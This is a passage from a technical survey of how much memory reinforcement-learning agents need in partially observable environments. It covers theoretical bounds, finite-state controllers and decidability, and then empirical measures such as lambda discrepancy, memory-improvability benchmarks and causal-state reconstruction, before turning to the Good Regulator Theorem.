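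The belief state is always an information state, but some problems have a simpler one. An agent maintaining a machine that wears out unseen between inspections needs to know only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. It can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears. An agent that sees the state of its environment several steps late needs only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since that state occurred.

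An information state can still contain more than the best policy uses, because it must give the expected reward of every action, not just identify the best one. In the T-maze whose sign displays its own reliability, an information state must distinguish all six combinations of colour and reliability, although the agent needs only the colour. For the same reason, an information state for the tiger problem takes infinitely many values, not just the five that the best policy tracks.

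### When the summary is only approximate

Subramanian and colleagues also work out how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect summary. The agent has a model that estimates the reward and the next summary from the current summary and action. At step t, let εₜ be the largest error in the expected reward, over all histories and actions. Let δₜ be the largest error in the probabilities of the next summary, measured by adding up the absolute differences. For a task of T steps, define

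αₜ = εₜ + ρₜ δₜ + αₜ₊₁, with α = 0 after the last step,

where ρₜ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the model assigns to summaries at the next step. The agent's policy then earns at most 2α₁ less than the best policy.

The term εₜ is the error about the immediate reward. The error about the next summary, δₜ, is multiplied by ρₜ because it matters only to the extent that summaries differ in value. The last term adds the errors from all later steps. The factor of 2 appears because the agent may both overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the one it rejects.

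Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the reward error and the error about the next summary are both 0.01 at every step. The agent then loses at most 0.65 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, and at most 51.5 out of 100 over 100 steps. Reward errors add up in proportion to the number of steps, but the effect of errors about the next summary grows roughly with the square of that number, because an early error can affect everything that follows.

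Tasks without an end usually have a discount factor β below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts only βᵏ as much as an immediate one. For these, Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the bound

loss ≤ 2(ε + βρδ) / (1 − β).

With β = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, this comes to 101, which guarantees nothing because the greatest possible total is 100. With both errors at 0.001, it comes to about 10.

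These bounds cover the worst case, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose an agent in the T-maze remembers the sign's colour but forgets its reliability, which is equally likely to be 60%, 75% or 90%. It will estimate every sign's reliability at 75%, an error of up to 0.15, so the bound on its loss is 0.30. Its actual loss is zero, because following the colour is the best choice at all three reliabilities.

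An approximate summary can also be accurate and yet useless as memory, because the agent has to be able to update it from the old summary, the latest action and the latest observation. Subramanian and colleagues list this as a separate condition. For example, suppose an agent's sensor is right 50.4% of the time. If the agent calculated its belief from the full history and rounded it to the nearest 1%, the result would never be off by more than half a percentage point. But if it stores only the rounded belief, the first reading moves that belief from 0.5 to 0.504, which rounds back to 0.50. The same happens after every later reading, so the agent never learns anything.

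### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is an agent with a fixed number of memory states. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) defines such an agent by two rules. The agent uses one to choose an action based on its current memory state, and the other to choose its next memory state based on the current one, the action and the resulting observation.

The tiger problem shows how the achievable reward depends on the number of memory states. Suppose that after the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again. Four possible controllers earn these averages:

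| Memory states | When the controller opens a door | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | −1.00 |
| 4 | At a lead of two for the left or one for the right | −0.95 |
| 5 | At a lead of two for either side | 1.08 |
| 7 | At a lead of three for either side | 0.98 |

Giving the controller a fourth state barely raises the best achievable reward, but a fifth raises it enough to make the problem worth playing. More memory never lowers the best achievable reward, since a controller with seven states could copy the one with five, but here the extra two states don't raise it either.

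In other problems, more memory always helps. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of the agent's two actions earns 1 and moves it to the next cell, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The cells that require the less common action are farther and farther apart. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which many cells share. It can always work out where it is from its full history, so it can earn 1 at every step, for a total of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. The best deterministic policy that uses only the current colour earns 1 twice, then loses 1 and starts again, for a total of about 4.

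A controller with k memory states could ignore the colours, take the right action in the first k − 1 cells and then take the wrong one in the kth. The wrong action returns it to the first cell as its cycle starts again. Its average reward is 1 − 2/k per step, or 0.5 with 4 states, 0.8 with 10 and 0.98 with 100. No finite controller that ignores the colours can earn 1 at every step, because its actions eventually repeat in a cycle and the required pattern never does.

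Acting at random can make up for some missing memory. In another example from Sinha and Mahajan, an agent that observes and remembers nothing does best by choosing one of its two actions with probability of about 0.39 at each step. An agent gains nothing from random choices if it remembers its full history or can change its rule according to a clock, which is itself a form of memory.

*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, characterises the deterministic behaviours that finite memory can produce. The agent must take one action per observation, no action may depend on later observations, and the agent's strategy must have only finitely many causal states.

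A strategy of taking a different action at every fifth step, for example, has five causal states. A strategy that depends on whether the agent has seen a perfect square number of 1s has infinitely many, because the gaps between squares keep growing, so any two different counts eventually require different actions. But the memory needed grows slowly with the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the agent needs a counter with at most 1,001 values, or about 10 bits.

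### Why no algorithm can always find the smallest memory

When a task has no fixed end, it may be impossible to calculate how much memory it demands. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that whether a POMDP has a policy that achieves a given value is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP. According to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, the problem is undecidable even when the agent observes nothing and only has to reach a goal. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that it is also undecidable for tasks with a discount factor.

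Suppose an agent must reach a goal with a probability above some threshold. If some policy can do this, then following it for a finite number of steps is also enough, because the chance of reaching the goal within n steps approaches the overall chance as n grows. A finite number of steps requires only finitely many memory states, so one could test every deterministic controller with one state, then every one with two, and so on. Each test requires solving linear equations.

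This search finds the smallest sufficient memory if some finite memory is enough, and otherwise it never ends. No algorithm can calculate when to stop the search, because such an algorithm would also answer the undecidable question. Therefore, no computable function of the problem's size sets an upper limit on the memory an agent may need.

An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this difficulty if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so an agent that remembers those steps and then acts arbitrarily loses less than 0.01. But even with only two possible observations per step, a plan for every history of this length would have to cover 2⁶⁶ sequences, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. Golowich and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even some near-optimal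 policies have no reasonably short description.

Fixing the amount of memory in advance makes some of these questions decidable, but they can still be hard. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) concerns whether an agent with a small memory can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as desired. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly.

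### When recent history is enough

If each observation reveals enough about the hidden state, an agent can act well from a short window of recent history. Golowich and colleagues make this precise with a condition called observability. Let b and b′ be any two beliefs about the hidden state, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities they give to the current observation. The environment is γ-observable if

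‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖,

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences and γ is greater than zero. In other words, beliefs that differ must also predict noticeably different observations. For the switch whose sensor is right 90% of the time, γ is 0.8.

Even when the probabilities of the observations differ between every two states, an observation may not help tell two beliefs about the state apart. Suppose there are four states and four possible observations, A to D. The first state produces A or B with equal probability, the second C or D, the third A or C, and the fourth B or D. An agent that is evenly split between the first two states expects all four observations equally, and so does an agent that is evenly split between the last two.

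To show that old history loses its importance, Golowich and colleagues compare a belief based on the full history with one that starts from complete ignorance t steps ago and uses only the actions and observations since then. They first measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and approximate probabilities. A change of state never widens this gap, and an observation narrows it, on average, by the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions for that observation. Under observability, different beliefs give different predictions, so the gap keeps shrinking on average.

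This argument shows only that the gap shrinks slowly. With a different measure of divergence, Golowich and colleagues prove that it shrinks exponentially. Leaving aside constant factors, the expected difference after t steps is at most

S (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ,

where S is the number of hidden states. In a task of H steps, an agent can therefore come within ε of the best possible reward with a window of about

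log(SH/ε) / γ⁴

steps, again up to a constant. Doubling the length of the task adds only a fixed number of steps to the window, but halving γ makes it sixteen times as long. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result with an alternative bound that has γ² in place of γ⁴ but an extra logarithmic factor.

The guarantee holds on average over histories. A misleading observation can push the two beliefs further apart, and the window may give a poor estimate after a rare history.

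The T-maze violates the condition. In the corridor, one possible belief assigns probability 1 to the reward being in the upper arm, and another assigns probability 1 to the lower arm. The difference between them is 2, the largest possible, but they predict the same observation, so no γ above zero satisfies the condition. An agent whose window doesn't reach back to the coloured square has to guess at the junction.

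A positive γ may be of little use if it is small. Suppose the squares were numbered, so the agent knew its position, and each square had a tint that indicated the correct arm 51% of the time. Then γ would be 0.02, and 1/γ⁴ would be 6.25 million. The agent would need thousands of tinted squares to be confident of the correct arm, whereas remembering the first square would be enough.

Observability is sufficient but not necessary for a short memory window. For example, if the environment moved the reward at random every ten steps, anything more than ten steps old would be irrelevant, however little the observations revealed.

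### Agents smaller than their environment

If an agent's memory is too small for the best policy, it has to choose what to keep. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, describes the trade-off between the number of bits stored and the errors that result. Suppose an agent has to remember the signs from a long series of T-mazes at once, with R bits of memory per maze. If the two colours are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate D satisfies

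R = 1 − H(D),

where H(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. This gives the following results:

| Bits per maze | Correct turns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% |
| 0.75 | 95.8% |
| 1 | 100% |

The first quarter of a bit per maze raises the agent's accuracy almost seven times as much as the last quarter. With half a bit per maze, the agent could remember every second sign exactly and guess the rest, but it would be right only 75% of the time. To do better, it has to encode many signs together and accept a few errors spread among them. An agent in a single maze can't do this, because its memory has either one state, which stores nothing, or at least two, which are enough to store the sign exactly.

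What a small agent should remember also depends on whether its goal is prediction or reward. Suppose an agent with two memory states walks down a T-maze corridor of 20 squares with the flickering light always in view. It can use its one bit to track the light or to remember the sign. Once it has synchronised, tracking the light reduces its uncertainty about the next flash by about 0.2 bits per step compared with watching only the latest flash, or as much as 4 bits over the corridor. Remembering the sign reduces its uncertainty about the reward by only 1 bit. An agent that learned only to predict would therefore do better to track the light, and would then have to guess which way to turn at the junction.

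Kim describes the same problem in the design of world models, learned models that predict how an environment will change. A model trained to reconstruct every image may use its limited capacity for details that don't affect the choice of action. Earlier systems built for control, such as the game-playing program MuZero, avoided this by learning a state that preserves values and rewards instead of images.

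In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that every real agent is in this position because it is part of the world it acts in. Earlier research limited the agent's information, but they consider such a limit hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. They instead treat the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. The agent occupies a finite region of the grid, so the world always has more capacity than the agent. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent's surroundings form a POMDP with infinitely many states.

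An environment with infinitely many hidden states may still demand little memory, since most of those states may have no effect on the agent's reward. Lewandowski and colleagues' case for continual learning depends on a particular goal, called interactivity. An agent with this goal seeks behaviour that becomes increasingly complex but that it can still predict from its past experience. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while larger deep linear networks sustained more of it. An agent with an ordinary task, such as the T-maze, may have nothing more to learn once it has a policy that works.

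### One policy for several environments

An agent may need more memory if the same policy has to work in several environments. Suppose that pressing the left button always earns a reward in one environment, and pressing the right button always does in another. Acting well in either environment alone takes no memory. An agent that could be in either has to try a button and then remember which one earns the reward, which takes one bit.

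*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. A multi-environment POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but possibly different transitions, observation probabilities and rewards. A policy's value is its expected reward in the environment where it does worst. The model assigns no probabilities to the environments, so the agent has no prior belief about which one it is in.

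This can make acting at random useful. If the agent can press a button only once, either fixed choice earns nothing in one of the two environments. A coin flip earns 0.5 on average in both, so its worst-case average is higher. In a single POMDP, by contrast, an agent that remembers its full history never needs to act at random.

Bovy and colleagues study when the extra environments make planning harder by supposing that someone secretly picks the environment at random. For some classes of problem, the result is another problem of the same class. This is true of environments that give no useful observations, and of environments whose transitions and observations are deterministic. Finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is NP-complete for both classes, and it remains so with several environments.

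When an agent sees the full state of a single known environment, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy, which needs only the current state and time. If the agent could be in any of several such environments and isn't told which, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning in POMDPs generally.

Limiting the agent's memory doesn't remove the difficulty added by having several environments. Bovy and colleagues show that, for several kinds of finite-state controller, deciding whether some controller of that kind can reach a given value is NP-complete in a single POMDP. With several environments, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

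## How can memory demand be measured from experience?

The calculations so far have assumed that someone knows the environment's probabilities. A designer who puts an agent into an unfamiliar environment usually has only a record of actions, observations and rewards, or the scores of agents trained there. Researchers have proposed several ways to judge memory demand from such evidence. (Reading memory out of a trained network is a separate matter, because it reveals what an agent holds, not what its environment requires.)

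### Comparing two estimates of value

Allen and colleagues detect a need for memory by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The value of an observation is the total reward an agent can expect after it, given the agent's policy. The full-return estimate averages the rewards that actually followed the observation. The one-step estimate adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation:

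- full return: V(o) = E[all later rewards | o]
- one step: V(o) = E[next reward + V(next observation) | o]

If the current observation contains everything from the past that affects reward, the two estimates match. Otherwise they can differ, because the one-step estimate discards each observation as soon as the next one arrives.

Take a T-maze with one corridor square, a reward of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one, and no discounting. For an agent that always turns up, the estimates are:

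| | Blue start | Red start | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| One step | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The full-return estimate links each colour to the reward that follows it. The one-step estimate uses the value of the corridor square, which looks the same after either colour and is worth ½ on average. The gap between the two estimates is therefore ½ at each coloured square. For an agent that turns at random, every estimate is ½ and there is no gap. An agent that turns upward with probability p has a gap of |p − ½|, so the need for memory goes undetected only when p = ½.

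A parameter λ between 0 and 1 interpolates between the one-step estimate (λ = 0) and the full-return estimate (λ = 1). If Q(o, a) is the estimated value of taking action a after observation o, the lambda discrepancy of a policy is

Λ = ‖Q for λ₁ − Q for λ₂‖,

where the bars stand for an overall size, such as the root mean square over the observations and actions that occur.

Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy gives a non-zero discrepancy for two given values of λ, almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy chosen at random has zero probability of being one. The proof relies on the discrepancy being an analytic function of the policy's probabilities, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or non-zero almost everywhere. Allen and colleagues also prove that the discrepancy is zero for every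 policy if each observation can come from only one hidden state.

The discrepancy can also be zero when an agent does need memory. In the Parity Check environment, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and should go up only if the colours match (red with pink, or blue with cyan). Neither colour predicts anything alone, so both estimates are zero at every observation, whatever the policy. Allen and colleagues found that giving the agent one bit of memory with a random update rule almost always makes the discrepancy nonzero, because some information about the first colour makes the second informative. Changing the probabilities of the starting colours also makes it nonzero, so they consider such cases rare.

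False alarms are also possible. Suppose that either turn earns 1 after a blue start and 0 after a red start. The gap is ½ at each colour under every policy, but remembering the colour can't increase the reward. The lamp task with the flickering light produces a subtler false alarm. The best policy ignores the light, but almost every other policy lets it slightly influence the choice of button. The expected reward then depends on future flashes, which the full history predicts better than the latest flash alone. A discrepancy therefore shows that memory would improve the prediction of reward under a given policy, but the agent may not need memory to act well.

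The size of the discrepancy also doesn't indicate how many bits the agent needs. In Allen and colleagues' T-maze, the correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1. Without discounting, the two estimates after a blue start are 4 and 1.95. That gap is about four times as large as in the example above, though the agent still needs only one bit. The root mean square also shrinks as the corridor grows, because the coloured squares make up a smaller share of the steps. For the always-up agent with rewards of 1 and 0, it falls from 0.29 with one corridor square to 0.05 with a hundred. Allen and colleagues did find that, within a single T-maze and for a fixed policy, the discrepancy grew as they made the observations more ambiguous.

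The choice of λ matters when delays are long. An estimate with parameter λ is the value the policy would have if, after each step, the environment redrew its hidden state with probability 1 − λ from those that fit the current observation. With n corridor squares, the probability of reaching the junction, n + 1 steps away, without a redraw is λⁿ⁺¹, so the estimate after a blue start is ½ + ½λⁿ⁺¹. The gap between the estimates for λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.95 is 0.45 with one corridor square but only 0.003 with a hundred. Setting the larger λ to 1 avoids this, but a full return includes the randomness of every later step, so the estimate needs more data.

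A designer can approximate how much memory an environment demands by adding memory until the discrepancy disappears. In the T-maze, one bit that stores the colour is enough to make the two estimates agree everywhere. Allen and colleagues tried a version of this on small standard problems, including the tiger problem. They adjusted a memory's update rule to reduce the discrepancy, then trained a policy that used the memory, which earned more reward.

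For larger problems, they added the discrepancy to the training objective of a recurrent network, which learned two value estimates with different λ and a penalty for any difference between them. They tested it with 30 runs on each of four tasks:

- Battleship, in which the agent sees only whether its last shot hit;
- a version of PacMan with short-range sensors;
- two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to find the good rocks among 11 or 15.

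The penalty improved final performance and learning speed on all four tasks. On the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents quickly learned to leave the area at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. On the small problems, the ordinary recurrent network was already close to the best possible score, so the penalty made little difference. These results show the discrepancy is a useful training signal, but they are weaker evidence that it measures memory demand, because the theorems apply to value estimates that have converged, and the networks' estimates had not.

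### Listing the past moments that matter

Wang and colleagues ask which past moments an environment's next step depends on. A set D of time steps is a Memory Demand Structure for a history if

P(next observation, reward | whole history) = P(next observation, reward | observations and actions at the times in D).

The complete history always qualifies, so memory demand is measured using the set with the fewest or the most recent steps. Several sets can be equally small. For example, if a switch stays on once the agent has turned it on, any one step at which the agent turned it on or saw it on is enough to predict that it will stay on.

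In Wang and colleagues' Memory Complexity Polynomial, the coefficient of xᵏ is the number of bits that the step k steps ago contributes to predicting the next observation and reward. This contribution can depend on which other steps one already knows, so they average it over every order in which one could learn the steps. For example, suppose the next symbol is 0 if the last two coin flips matched and 1 if they differed. Whichever flip one learns first contributes nothing, and the other then contributes 1 bit. Averaging over both orders gives each flip half a bit, so the polynomial is ½ + ½x.

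At the junction of a T-maze with one corridor square, the reward depends on the present turn and on the colour seen two steps earlier, so the structure contains those two moments. If the agent turns at random, neither the turn nor the colour predicts the reward on its own, so the polynomial is ½ + ½x².

For a T-maze of eight steps, Wang and colleagues average over the whole run and give the polynomial

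⅛ [(1 + x + x² + … + x⁶) + ½(1 + x⁷)].

The last term describes the turn. The seven terms before it should be zero, because the definition measures how well the past predicts the next observation, and the next corridor square looks the same after either starting colour. They are instead given as 1 bit each, on the grounds that the agent has to retain the colour throughout.

The measure therefore doesn't directly describe what an agent must hold at a given time. Finding that requires looking ahead to later steps and collecting every past moment that appears in their structures. In the task where the agent repeats the coin flip from four steps ago, each reward depends on one old flip and the current action, and the polynomial is ½ + ½x⁴. Its coefficients add up to 1 bit, although the agent must hold four bits.

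The structure can also include a moment that the best policy doesn't need. Wang and colleagues built a set of tasks by delaying each reward in an existing task by k steps. The reward at time t then depends on what happened at time t − k, so the structure is {t − k, t}. But the delay changes the timing of the rewards and not their total, so the same policy remains best. In the lamp task, an agent with delayed rewards would have to remember whether its recent presses were correct to predict the next reward, but it would only have to press the button that matches the lamp it sees now to earn the reward. The structure in this case is the history required for prediction, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the least history required for optimal decisions.

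Two other sets of tasks really do require memory. In one, the first k observations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each later observation is the sum of the previous k with the whole-number part removed. The agent earns 1 for naming which of eight equal intervals will contain the next number. The polynomial is

(3/k)(1 + x + … + xᵏ⁻¹),

which always totals 3 bits, enough to pick one of eight intervals. The total stays the same as k rises, although the agent has to keep k − 1 earlier numbers.

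In the other set, each observation is the current state plus or minus a fraction w of the previous state. Expressed in observations, the current state depends on the entire history, so the structure contains every past step. Yet if the observation is z and the fraction is added, an agent that has worked out the previous state can find the current one from

current state = z − w × previous state.

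It needs to store only the previous state, however long the history is.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on these tasks for a million steps per run, with 10 random seeds for each setting. Raising k in the sum tasks reduced performance for every kind of memory they tried, with both training algorithms. A simple recurrent network did about as well as the more elaborate LSTM (long short-term memory) on sums, but clearly worse on sums of squares. Performance fell more when the rule depended on the first observation of the run than when it changed over time, probably because the agent had to remember that observation.

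Delaying the rewards also reduced performance in a task that required no memory, and agents with memory did no better there than those without it. In a pole-balancing task, longer delays had no consistent effect. A drop in performance as a task gets harder is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the task demands more memory.

Wang and colleagues derived their structures and polynomials from the known rules of environments they had designed. They say the polynomial takes so much computation that it is practical mainly for such environments. An estimate from experience would require the joint probabilities of many past steps. With two actions and two observations, ten steps have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations.

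### Comparing scores with and without the missing information

A more practical approach is to train agents with different amounts of information and compare their scores. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment memory improvable if agents with more information about its state do better than agents with less, other things being equal. Its benchmark, POBAX, is a collection of such environments.

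The lower score usually comes from an agent that acts on the current observation alone. The higher score can come from an agent that sees the full state, or from one with "perfect memory", whose observation includes everything useful from the past. In Battleship, perfect memory means a chart of all previous hits and misses, while the full state also includes the positions of the ships.

The choice between them matters, because no amount of memory can supply information that the history doesn't contain. The best achievable scores in some simple tasks illustrate this:

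| Task | No memory | Perfect memory | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, reliable sign | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| T-maze, sign right 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guessing a coin tossed out of sight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tiger problem, average per step | −1.00 | 1.08 | 10 |

In the coin task, knowing the full state doubles the score, but memory doesn't improve it. In the tiger problem, memory accounts for about 2 of the 11 points between the lowest and highest scores.

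POBAX covers several kinds of hidden information. Its tasks include the T-maze, RockSample, Battleship, two mazes where the agent sees only a few squares, simulated walking robots that sense only velocities or see only single images, and a survival game that hides the player's inventory. Tao and colleagues ran three learning methods with memory on each task, with 30 random seeds. All three scored above the agent that saw only the current observation and below the agent with more information.

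The gap measures how much reward the missing information is worth, not how many bits the agent must store. In the POBAX T-maze, which has the same rewards as Allen and colleagues' version, the best undiscounted return is 4 with memory and 1.95 without. With ten corridor squares and a discount factor of 0.9, these fall to 1.26 and 0.61, so the gap shrinks from 2.05 to 0.64 although the agent still needs one bit. Converting a gap into an amount requires a series of agents with different memory sizes, like the tiger controllers with one, four, five and seven states. (Martin and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without artifacts varied the number of weights instead.)

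*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier comparison of 13 kinds of network, trained on 15 partially observable tasks at three levels of difficulty in more than 1,700 runs. Total reward per episode always lies between −1 and 1. The table compares a network without memory with the best performer overall, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). The first two rows are the paper's averages, and the third follows from them.

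| Tasks | No memory | GRU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.067 | 0.349 | 0.28 |
| The 13 that are not mazes | −0.010 | 0.326 | 0.34 |
| The two maze tasks | about 0.57 | about 0.50 | about −0.07 |

The network without memory did better than the GRU in the mazes, even though an agent that remembers where it has been could search more efficiently. Morad and colleagues point out that an agent can cover many mazes by following a wall, which requires no memory, and that choosing somewhat randomly helps it escape loops. They also found that a network without memory nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task with hidden positions once its input included the time. An agent may therefore need only the time to earn some of the reward that seems to require a record of the past.

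A small or negative gap can also mean that training failed. In Battleship, all 13 of Morad and colleagues' networks earned nearly the same reward, which would suggest that memory doesn't help. But Tao and colleagues found a clear gap in their version of the game. They attribute such disagreements to differences in training settings and methods. They left a third maze out of POBAX because none of their learning methods could handle it, so its scores couldn't have been used to measure its memory demand.

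An agent with memory may also score better for reasons other than memory. When Tao and colleagues hid part of the state from simulated robots, recurrent networks often did better than memoryless networks that saw the full state. This happened in position-only versions of two robots, Ant and Walker. Since the full state leaves nothing to remember, the recurrent networks must have had some other advantage, such as being easier to train. Network size and the number of environments running in parallel also changed the scores, so Tao and colleagues recommend fixing both for each task before comparing agents.

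### Rebuilding the causal states

Reconstructing the causal states is the most ambitious approach, because it yields a number of states and a number of bits. Garrone (2025), in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, describes a procedure for a process without inputs:

1. Convert the data into a sequence of symbols.
2. Choose a history length L by minimising the Bayesian information criterion, −2 log(likelihood) + k log N, where k is the number of parameters and N is roughly the number of symbols. The second term penalises long histories, which need more parameters.
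3. For each history of length L, count how often each symbol comes next, and discard rare histories.
4. Group histories whose next-symbol probabilities differ by no more than a set tolerance.
5. For each group and symbol, find the group that most often comes next. From these transitions, calculate the long-run share of time in each group, and take the entropy of these shares as the statistical complexity.

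The fixed window can add a group that isn't a causal state, even with unlimited data. For the even process with L = 4, a history of four 1s isn't enough to determine whether the current run is even or odd, so the procedure puts it in a third group unless the tolerance is wide enough to merge it with another. The three groups occur 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, which would give an entropy of 1.5 bits instead of the true 0.918. But the procedure uses the long-run shares implied by the most common transitions. None of these leads from the other two groups to the third, so the third group's share is zero and the estimate is correct at 0.918 bits, although the list has one group too many.

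Grouping histories only by their predictions for the next symbol can cause the opposite error, merging states that differ. Suppose each binary symbol repeats the one ten steps earlier with probability 0.9 and is otherwise the opposite. A predictor must store the last ten symbols, which takes 10 bits, because each will affect a later symbol within ten steps. But only the oldest affects the next symbol, so this method finds two groups and gives an estimate of at most 1 bit. Comparing predictions for the next ten symbols would separate all 1,024 states but require far more data.

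Memory in the same source can go undetected if the record is short. Histories shorter than ten symbols don't improve prediction at all, and a model that uses ten symbols requires 1,024 probabilities. The criterion selects a model with that many parameters only after about 12,000 symbols, so with a record of 5,000 it would select the memoryless model. If the repeated symbol were twenty steps back, the record would need more than 20 million symbols.

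Too little data can also make one state look like several. A fair coin has one causal state, but its estimated probabilities vary by chance from one history to another. With 100 occurrences of each history and a tolerance of 0.1, about 44% of pairs of histories would appear to differ. With 1,000 occurrences of each, this falls to about 2%, but observing every history of length ten that often takes about a million symbols.

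A similar bias affects estimates of excess entropy. The entropy of long blocks comes out too low in a finite sample, because some blocks are over-represented by chance. This makes the source look more predictable as the blocks grow. From 10,000 blocks of ten coin flips, a direct calculation finds that past and future share about 0.3 bits, when the true figure is zero. (Garrone adds one to every count, which reduces this bias for a coin.)

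How the data are converted into symbols can matter as much as how much data there is. Garrone applied the procedure to a simulation of caregivers and elderly people. The criterion gave L = 0, meaning no memory, when the symbols were coarse and the data were pooled across all pairs. When the symbols recorded the order of successive values and each pair had its own record, some memory appeared, mainly in a measure of how walkable the surroundings were. Garrone notes that coarse symbols can hide real dependence on the past and that overly fine ones can make noise look like structure.

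An environment that responds to actions requires still more data, because each sequence of actions needs its own counts. With two actions and two observations, seeing every ten-step history 1,000 times would take about a billion steps. Even then, the counts would cover only the actions that the agent's policy tries.

### Results for one T-maze

The table shows these measures for the T-maze with one corridor square and rewards of 1 and 0, where the agent needs one bit of memory to turn correctly. The results hold when there is enough data for them to be exact and a new run begins after each turn.

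| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Lambda discrepancy, one step against full return | A gap of ½ at each coloured square if the agent always turns up, and 0 if it turns at random |
| Memory Demand Structure at the junction | The present turn and the colour two steps earlier |
| Memory Complexity Polynomial at the junction, with random turns | ½ + ½x² |
| Memory-improvability gap | 0.5, from a score of 0.5 without memory and 1 with it |
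| Causal states, from complete predictions | Six states and 2.58 bits, of which 1 bit is the colour and 1.58 bits are the position, which the agent can see |
| Causal states, grouped by the next step only | Four states and, from how often each occurs, 1.92 bits, with the two colours merged until the junction |

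## Does good performance force an agent to carry this memory?

An agent can act optimally from its belief state, but this doesn't prove that every agent that acts well must hold one. To show that memory is necessary, we have to derive a fact about an agent's internal state from its performance.

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme around results of this kind. A selection theorem identifies features that evolution, training or market competition will favour in agents across a broad class of environments. It need not describe the selection process, because if all the agents that perform best share a feature, any process that rewards performance should tend to produce it.

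### The Good Regulator Theorem

An early result of this kind came from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that regulates a system successfully and simply, including a brain, must be a model of that system. In their set-up, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. They count regulation as successful if the entropy of z is as low as possible.

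Suppose the weather is cold or hot with equal probability. A room is comfortable if its regulator heats it in cold weather or cools it in hot weather, and uncomfortable otherwise. A regulator that always cools in hot weather but heats in only 80% of cold spells makes the room comfortable 90% of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the regulator also always heats in cold weather, the entropy falls to zero.

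The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to s and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by making the more common outcome even more common. An optimal regulator's responses to the same s must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each s doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a function from the system's events to the regulator's responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, because they vary their responses without changing the outcome, and they describe these regulators as unnecessarily complex.

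The function can be trivial. If the outcome depends only on the regulator's response, a regulator that always does the same thing achieves zero entropy, and its "model" contains no information about the system. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies its input would also count as a model. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good results either, since a regulator that always made the room uncomfortable would achieve it too.

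The more serious problem for the question of memory is that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state, s, and respond to it directly, so the regulator has nothing to remember. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows the outcome to depend partly on chance, but its regulator acts only once, so it still has no use for memory.

### The Internal Model Principle

The Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory, does concern internal state. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in 1976 for linear control systems, and Wonham later extended it to simple systems with discrete states.

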